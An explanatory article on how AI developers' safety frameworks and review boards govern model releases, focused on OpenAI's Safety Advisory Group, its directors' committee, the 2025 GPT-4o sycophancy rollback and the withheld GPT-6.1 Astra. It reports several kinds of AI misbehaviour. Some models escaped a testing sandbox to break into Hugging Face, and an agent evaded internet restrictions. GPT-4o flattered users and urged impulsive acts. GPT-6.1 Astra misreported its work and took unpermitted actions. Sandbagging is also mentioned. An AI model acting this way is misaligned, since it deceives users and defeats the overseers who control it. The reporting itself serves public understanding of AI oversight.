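# Can an internal safety review board reject an AI release that complies with company policy?

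## Review boards, written safety policies and the gap between them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangers it tests its models for, what safeguards those dangers require, and who decides whether to release a model. Developers publish these documents under names such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, the first appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published one and the research organisation METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published a primer on the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework, and four more joined them later. Twelve frameworks had been published by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California now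 requires its largest developers to have one.

Some developers also have a standing body that examines releases in advance. Its members may be staff, directors or outsiders, and companies call it a safety group, an ethics committee or a governance board; here, "review board" covers all of these. Much of a board's work is checking releases against the framework. If a release passes that check but the members still think it is a bad idea, the question is whether they can stop it, and whether they should be able to. Most boards deliberate in private, so the public evidence is largely what companies have written about their boards' powers, with far fewer accounts of boards using them.

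### How a release passes through a framework

The twelve frameworks differ a good deal, but METR found common elements in them. All twelve describe safeguards for release, some form of accountability and a way to update the document. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger a requirement for stronger safeguards, and nine state conditions for halting a release.

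METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, shows how a safety policy applies to a single model. To assess hacking risk, staff first test the model, trying hard to draw out its full ability because an attacker would do the same. They then check whether it reaches the threshold, which in this example is solving, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If it does, then before outside release the developer must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking functions, watch for criminal use, and train and filter the model against harmful requests. Some danger will remain even with these safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether to accept this residual risk.

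On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that stronger safeguards must follow.

Companies differ in who makes the final release decision. In the frameworks that METR excerpted, Cohere's chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist, while Naver leaves it to the board of directors or that board's risk committee. At Microsoft, executives decide after reading a recommendation, which must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. A review board, where one exists, normally acts just before this decision, reading the evidence staff have gathered and passing a finding to whoever decides.

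Few companies have described such a body in any detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that ten earned at least half marks for having a protocol for release decisions. Only G42 had set up a dedicated risk committee of managers, and OpenAI had by far the most developed advisory committee. Most of the frameworks did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto.

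### Compliance and acceptability

A compliance review checks whether a release is compliant, meaning that it meets every requirement of the safety framework. An acceptability judgement is a decision about whether the release should go ahead, all things considered, whether or not it is compliant.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy promised an outside review about once a year. According to METR's excerpt of the policy, the review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the right people had written and signed the right reports without assessing whether the model was safe.

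The case for judging whether a release's risk is acceptable, separately from whether the release complies with policy, depends on the company's risk criteria sometimes being wrong or incomplete for a model that did not exist when the company wrote them. In standard risk management, as described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an organisation first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept, then identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria, and reduces them until they are acceptable. If the criteria are right and complete, a compliance review also shows whether the risk is acceptable.

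Written safety policies may be incomplete. Stelling and colleagues gave each of the twelve companies less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, because the definitions relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding, and they scored only published documents, so a company with good unpublished criteria would still do badly. But a review board that works from the published text has little guidance on how much risk to accept.

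### How a compliant release can still be unacceptable

The simplest case is a danger outside the policy's scope. For example, a hypothetical voice model could pass every test for weapons and hacking, yet let any caller imitate a stranger's daughter well enough to demand a ransom. Most frameworks cover between two and four kinds of risk. Meta's, in the version METR excerpted, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons; Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation. Stelling and colleagues found that almost no company had a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed.

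The company may also have set the threshold wrongly. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards once a model doubles a novice's chance of making a poison, and a new model raises that chance by 90%. The policy would not require the extra safeguards for that model. According to METR, one of xAI's conditions for release was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK, so a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have met that condition. Whether that limit is too lenient depends on how hard the benchmark pushes a model to lie, which a board might want to debate. METR warns in its example framework that the listed safeguards "may not actually be sufficient for their risk tier".

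Tests can also miss the danger. For example, a model might do poorly at hacking when testers give it ten minutes per task, but customers will let it run for a week. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model might also hide its abilities during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

Finally, a release can comply with the policy's wording but defeat its purpose. For example, a company whose policy requires a filter on its public chat service might install one, then sell unfiltered access to the same model through another channel. Standards could also decline gradually across the industry while each company remained compliant with its own policy. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to count its security as adequate if, for example, it matches what others apply to similar models. Stelling and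 colleagues worry that such comparisons, which several companies use, could let standards fall everywhere at once.

### Refusing under the policy and refusing beyond it

So far the boundary of compliance has looked sharp. Often it isn't, and the reason lies in how companies word their requirements.

Some requirements are numerical. Another of xAI's conditions was that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which a board can check just by counting. But OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind looks for a level of risk that is "appropriate". A board has to decide how much risk is too much before it can apply these words, so it makes all or much of the judgement about whether the risk is acceptable during the compliance review.

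Consider a filter that stops 95 of every 100 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model, and a board whose members think this is too few. What their refusal amounts to depends on the text in front of them:

- If the policy demands 97, the release fails it, and the board refuses under the policy by counting.
- If the policy demands safeguards that "sufficiently minimise" the risk, the board can find that 95 is insufficient. It still refuses under the policy, by interpreting it.
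- If the policy demands 95, the release is compliant, and a refusal goes beyond the policy.

The filter and the members' worry are the same in each case, but only the last refusal needs a power the framework does not give the board.

A board working with broadly worded rules may therefore seldom need to go beyond them. But the same breadth helps an executive who wants to release, because she can read "sufficiently" generously and plausibly claim compliance. Much then depends on who makes the final decision about what the wording means. Interpretation also has limits. A rule about weapons does not cover the ransom caller, however concerned the board may be, and members who said it did would be rewriting the policy while claiming to apply it.

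Whether a board can reject a compliant release without contradicting company policy depends on whether the policy only prohibits some releases or also deems others acceptable. A rule such as "Do not release above score X" prohibits releases above X but leaves the company free to decide about those below it. Amazon's framework has this form, since models "may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied", so a board could reject a compliant release without contradicting it. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a permission. A model that has reached a threshold for misuse "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" if, for example, the company judges the safeguards adequate. A board that accepted that judgement but still refused the release would contradict the framework and need some other authority for its decision.

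A company can also change its policy. Under Meta's framework, if a model seems to make a catastrophic attack possible, the company pauses and looks for other barriers that would still hinder the attacker. If it finds any, it updates the framework and repeats the assessment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had neared the critical cyber threshold. Neither practice necessarily loosens the policy, and OpenAI described its new safeguards as tougher. Still, if a board rejects a release for failing a policy requirement, a management that can amend the policy can change that requirement so that the release complies, and the board's rejection then goes beyond what the policy supports.

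### The scale of powers

Review boards differ in their power over releases they oppose. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses boards that only advise and boards that could delay or veto a release. The powers to demand evidence and to attach conditions fall between advice and delay.

| Power | What the board may do | What the decision-maker may still do |
|---|---|---|
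| Advise | Recommend for or against the release | Reject the recommendation |
| Demand evidence | Require further tests or an outside assessment | Supply the evidence and proceed |
| Impose conditions | Require, say, a stronger filter or fewer users | Meet the conditions, or drop the release |
| Delay | Hold the release until the company meets stated concerns | Meet the concerns and proceed |
| Veto | Stop the release | Ask a named higher body to reverse the decision |

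The steps are less distinct in practice. A board that demands evidence no existing test could provide effectively vetoes the release without having to defend a veto. When Meta's leadership team reviews residual risk, it can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. Meta's framework doesn't list outright refusal as an outcome of that step, although elsewhere it forbids the release of models above its "high" threshold.

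An override is a higher authority's decision to proceed against the board's finding. A veto that can be overridden may still be worth having. Schuett and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the company's directors could overturn the ethics board's decision only with the same voting majority that the ethics board had reached. They doubt that a body inside the company can make legally binding decisions, since senior management can disband it. An outside board can bind the company by contract, but the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores the board is liability for breach.

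A board with a stop-only power can refuse a release that others would approve, but it cannot approve one that others have refused. Its only mistakes are good releases that it blocks or delays. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a broader power for internal deployment, the use of a new system within the company that built it. Under this proposal, an independent oversight board makes the final decision, so it can approve a deployment as well as refuse it.

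None of this shows how much power a board has in practice. NVIDIA's framework gives its risk teams authority to "intervene" in product launches, which could mean anything from sending a memo about their concerns to halting the launch. An advisory board can have considerable influence if its members are willing to publish their advice or resign over it. A veto that no board has ever used may be meaningless, or it may be so effective that engineers fix problems before they submit the model. Written commitments are also imperfect evidence of what companies do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual published account of its test results, despite a commitment to share them, and that other companies may do more than they disclose.

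A company can also act cautiously without a powerful review board, because its chief executive can already hold back a model. In August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes these steps to the company and mentions no review board. Evidence of a board's power would be a case in which management meant to go ahead, the board refused, and the refusal held.

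## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee

OpenAI has two review boards. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is made up of company leaders who examine releases with dangerous abilities, using the company's safety framework. It can only advise the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can stop a release, apparently on wider grounds than the framework, but outsiders know very little about how it has used that power.

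### How a release moves through the Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets out SAG's job. Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, it reaches Critical, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

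To check whether a new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, which is OpenAI's High threshold for biology, staff first run automated tests on a version that hardly ever refuses requests. OpenAI chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold. Staff send the results to SAG in a Capabilities Report. SAG then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. SAG also considers how good the tests were, so it doesn't decide on the scores alone.

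For a model that has crossed the threshold, SAG also reads a Safeguards Report. Staff list there the ways in which the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk. SAG then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It has three options:

- It can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release.
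- It can ask for more evidence about how well they work.
- It can find them insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release, for example one to vetted customers only.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone they have chosen. That person decides whether to accept the residual risk and whether to release the model. The directors' committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it or order a different course "where necessary". Because this wording doesn't limit reversals to approvals, the directors could, on paper, also order a release that the chief executive had refused.

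### What SAG cannot do

SAG deals only with severe harms, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To become a tracked category, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, not possible in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The voice model that helps callers fake a kidnapping would very probably not meet these criteria, however cruel the calls. OpenAI handles lesser harms through its usage policies and other safety work. In 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework because the risks did not fit the criteria.

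SAG's three options also don't obviously include refusing a compliant release. If the members find the safeguards sufficient, their option is to recommend release. If they don't, they are supposed to propose what would make the release safe enough, and to keep their proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". According to an appendix, SAG also reports "any applicable risks" to leadership and explains its reasoning. A member could presumably use this to write that a compliant release still worried her, though leadership would be free to ignore it.

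Leadership also appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. An adviser who has opposed a popular release might therefore not be reappointed. Leadership can also decide without SAG, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule reasonably stops the group from holding up a release just by never finishing its review, but it makes no exception for a review that is slow because the evidence is bad.

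Within these limits, SAG has some influence. It makes the final decision when it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, and it approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how an ability could lead to disaster. Because "sufficiently minimize" is so loose, a sceptical group could find almost any set of safeguards insufficient.

Leadership could then override the finding, and the public might never learn of it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major release decisions, but it doesn't list SAG's recommendation among the things it will publish. Employees may ask for a summary of it, with some limits for sensitive material.

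The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. A release that fails to meet the framework's requirements in March could therefore pass in June with the same safeguards. A SAG member who thought a rival's recklessness was a poor reason to relax safeguards could object but could not block the release.

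SAG was an advisory body from the beginning. OpenAI created it in the first version of the framework, a beta published in December 2023, with the stated purpose of preparing leadership and the board for safety decisions. A separate Preparedness team was to gather proposed safeguards from around the company and run safety drills. The 2025 version changed the evidence SAG reviews more than its authority. Previously, staff added safeguards to a model and repeated the same ability tests. OpenAI came to regard this as flawed and now asks for evidence about each safeguard. This is probably a better way to find weaknesses, but it relies more on SAG's judgement because there is no longer a single score for the model with its safeguards in place.

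### The directors' committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee made recommendations to the full board (Carrier Management, 2024). Its members then included the chief executive, Sam Altman, which was awkward because the committee was meant to question release decisions that were ultimately his. In September 2024 OpenAI reconstituted the committee without him and announced that the committee could delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed".

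On this wording, the committee could hold up a compliant release, because a safety concern need not be a breach of the framework. However, it is unclear who decides when the company has addressed the concerns. The committee has something close to a veto if it makes that decision itself, since it can keep a model back for as long as it remains unconvinced. If management decides, the committee can do little more than raise the issue.

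The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for a set of undertakings. California recorded them in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware in a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, lists the undertakings paragraph by paragraph. Several concern the committee:

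- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models.
- It has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It may require the company to reduce risks, and this includes halting the release of a model.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board only, but may observe the company's board meetings.

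Another undertaking requires the company's own directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders, on safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The committee can now halt a release as well as delay it, which goes beyond what OpenAI announced in 2024. OpenAI has also promised this to two state officials, who may object if it withdraws that power.

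As the coalition describes them, the undertakings let the committee reject a release that complies with company policy. The committee can halt a release without finding that the company has breached the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote six months before the undertakings existed. The committee's members owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public, so they can ask whether a release would benefit humanity, a far broader question than whether its safeguards meet a standard. Under the rule about shareholders, if the committee holds back a profitable model that passed every test, the company's directors can't properly object that investors will lose money.

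The words "safety and security" limit the committee, but outsiders can't tell by how much because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets those words. Fraud by voice imitation may count as a safety matter, while a model that put many people out of work may not. The undertakings separately commit OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers. This suggests that the attorneys general were concerned about more than disasters with thousands of victims, though it doesn't show that the committee could halt a release over risks to teenagers.

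### Has the committee used its power?

The best public evidence comes from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times it had asked for information before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback.

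Court testimony from someone who was in the room is much better evidence than a company's description of its own procedures, and it shows that the committee has intervened. But the coalition could find no details of when or why. Because outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, they can't tell whether those releases complied with the framework, and so whether the committee was enforcing the policy or going beyond it.

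The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Management may have accepted that the committee had the final say, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management didn't mind. Kolter described requests, and we can't tell from a granted request what would have happened if management had refused.

The committee also needs to know about a problem before it can act. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. When the coalition wrote its report, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The undertakings call for a second such director by late October 2026.

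Paul Christiano appears to fill that seat. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is unlikely to treat compliance with company policy as proof of safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

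In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which raised the question of what the committee gets to hear. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI's decisions here were about safety in development, which the committee oversees, rather than about releasing a model. The coalition does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

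On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued over the incident. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee was supposed to supervise OpenAI, is a defendant along with the company, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state claims unfair business practices and public nuisance, and no court has yet ruled on either claim.

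### Two frameworks since May 2026

Since 28 May 2026, OpenAI has had a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
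|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Kinds of risk | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| At the highest cyber level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not release the model unless the residual risk is acceptable |
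| Role of SAG | Assesses whether safeguards are sufficient for each covered release | Gives recommendations that inform the written justification, "as available and appropriate" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents, and any model at a Critical level | Covers some cases, where a model might evade oversight |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one, and in some respects it is. Both describe the highest cyber level in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development. The newer document also gives SAG a smaller role.

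The coalition's complaint about outside testing is less convincing. It objects that the Preparedness Framework promises to work with outside testers while the newer document says only "may," but the promise applies only when OpenAI thinks the tests are warranted and suitable testers are available. The newer framework also covers much smaller disasters, and it includes manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and has set no measurable levels for it.

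Because OpenAI has two frameworks, a release can comply with one and violate the other. For example, if a model reached the highest cyber level before OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards, but OpenAI judged its residual risk acceptable, the release would satisfy the Frontier Governance Framework and breach the Preparedness Framework. If SAG objected, it would be enforcing company policy, but an executive could truthfully answer that the release met the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators. According to the coalition, OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it violates that framework.

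The Preparedness Framework, the stricter policy, may also be easier to change. SAG makes a recommendation on proposed changes, leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework go to the directors' committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight, and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days.

Neither document obliges OpenAI to release a model that passes. Under the newer one, a model with acceptable residual risk "may be deployed", so OpenAI could refuse to release it without contradicting the document. OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides. This is the same appendix that gives leadership the final decision and rules out a filibuster.

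### The end of the Preparedness team and the rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups. The source, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), comes from an incident monitor that uses AI-generated summaries, so it is thin evidence for anything beyond the basic fact. The change does not necessarily mean less testing. The important question for SAG is whether the staff who now write its reports have the time and independence to include bad news.

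eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, alongside the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework it announced on 18 August. The rewrite was late by OpenAI's own plan, because the April 2025 version contains no safeguards for Critical models and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. Before the update, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it because the model, given suitable tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In September, the coalition found that OpenAI had still not updated the framework.

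OpenAI had meanwhile restarted its largest training run on 28 August. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. Whether the restart complied depends on what counts as specifying them, because the framework has no rule about where OpenAI must do so. OpenAI listed measures for Astra, including isolated testing environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring. An executive could call that list a specification. The coalition calls the measures improvised and thinks OpenAI should have taken them from standards it had already written. Under the framework, SAG can advise on such a dispute, but leadership decides.

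On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. Such a rule would move the review earlier, when a company has spent less money and would lose less from a refusal.

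OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers a model's path from research through internal use to public release, and then incident response. Its headings concern technical safeguards such as isolation and monitoring, and none mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee.

Any new version of the Preparedness Framework will have to correct its description of the board committee. In the April 2025 appendix, the committee reviews decisions and the board can reverse them, but under the October 2025 undertakings, the committee can halt a release itself.

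## Two OpenAI release decisions: GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

OpenAI has disclosed much more about two of its release decisions than about the delays that Zico Kolter described in court. In April 2025 it shipped an update to GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT, although the model's behaviour seemed off to some of its testers. It withdrew the update within days. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest about its work than its predecessor and more likely to take unauthorised actions. Almost everything outsiders know about either decision comes from OpenAI.

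### What changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI explained the GPT-4o episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear.

OpenAI regularly updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff trained the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Separate signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight staff give each signal shapes the model's behavior.

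For the April update, staff added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A user who says he is leaving his job to sell candles may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls him brave and no rating to one that asks about his savings. Staff also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

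### How the update passed review

Staff ran the new model through sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but mainly to track progress rather than to block launches. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

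OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because such trials partly count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and staff had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well in the trial.

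The only warning came from experienced model designers, who talk to each new version before launch in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI says only that "we" made the decision, and doesn't name an executive or mention SAG or the directors' committee.

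The testers' warning was vague, although it looks obviously right in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out fine, so it's hard to know how much weight this warning deserved at the time.

### The rollback and the new launch rule

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

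ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, many of whom shared screenshots of fawning replies, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides praising users excessively, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and that this raised concerns about mental health. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" and mentioned that several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

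In the longer explanation, OpenAI changed its launch rules, promising to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it. It said it would block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", such as testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

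OpenAI did not name anyone who can block a release under this promise. Testers can say that a model feels wrong, as they did in April 2025, but OpenAI did not explain who decides whether their concern is serious enough, or what happens if the people who want to launch disagree. It gave testers' concerns a formal place in the decision but did not give testers a veto. It made the commitment in a blog post, so it is not part of the Preparedness Framework.

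### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it promoted the model partly on its good behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it "our most aligned model", meaning roughly the one that most reliably does what people intend. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in products, while GPT-6 Astra never did so in the test. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, saying that people must be able to trust models more as they do more on their own.

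The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The zero on OpenAI's test therefore didn't mean that the model would stay within authorised limits in every setting.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the company meant to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On Monday 28 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. The launch had been days or weeks away, according to the *Journal*'s report as relayed by the Greek news site reporter.gr in *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής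 νοημοσύνης*.

GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects:

- It was less honest about its work, sometimes giving users a false account of what it had or had not done.
- It was worse at "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for keeping to the actions a user has permitted. It went ahead with tasks without asking and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

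As a hypothetical example, a user might ask such a model why her shop's payment page is slow. A well-behaved model would find the cause and ask before changing anything. A model with these faults might rewrite the page without asking, send customer records to an outside service for analysis, and then falsely report that it had tested the new page. That false report would make it hard for her to discover the other two problems.

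By holding off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that wrote better than earlier ones, was better at finishing demanding tasks without help, and was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, presents the decision as a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when the model "hits friction". Jain says that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work.

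This account of how an improvement could cause a regression is plausible, because a model rewarded in training for getting past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have been sure of the cause. It planned further research into the root of the problems, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language report that also draws on the *Journal*. The press reports give no figures for either regression, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short of the bar.

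### What happened to the model afterwards

The refusal applied to the public release of this version. OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model, train it further with reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models on it. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

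The decision was also separate from the training pause OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. That pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said the agent was a different model, and the pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work. Like GPT-6 Astra, it reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was also OpenAI's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement. Seven weeks after refusing to release one model because of its behaviour, OpenAI had released another whose abilities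 ranked higher on the framework's scale than any model it had sold before. The two decisions are compatible because the framework allows a very dangerous ability if the safeguards are good enough. A more capable model that stays within its instructions may therefore be safer to release than a weaker one that does not.

### Who decided

OpenAI has not publicly said which person or body decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Press reports attribute the decision to the company. Jain's safety staff apparently supplied the evidence, and Jain explained the decision, but that doesn't show that Jain made it.

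In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI also wrote that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the directors' committee. This wording doesn't establish whether either body reviewed the Astra decision. Kolter's two formal requests for delay cannot have included Astra, since he testified about them in May.

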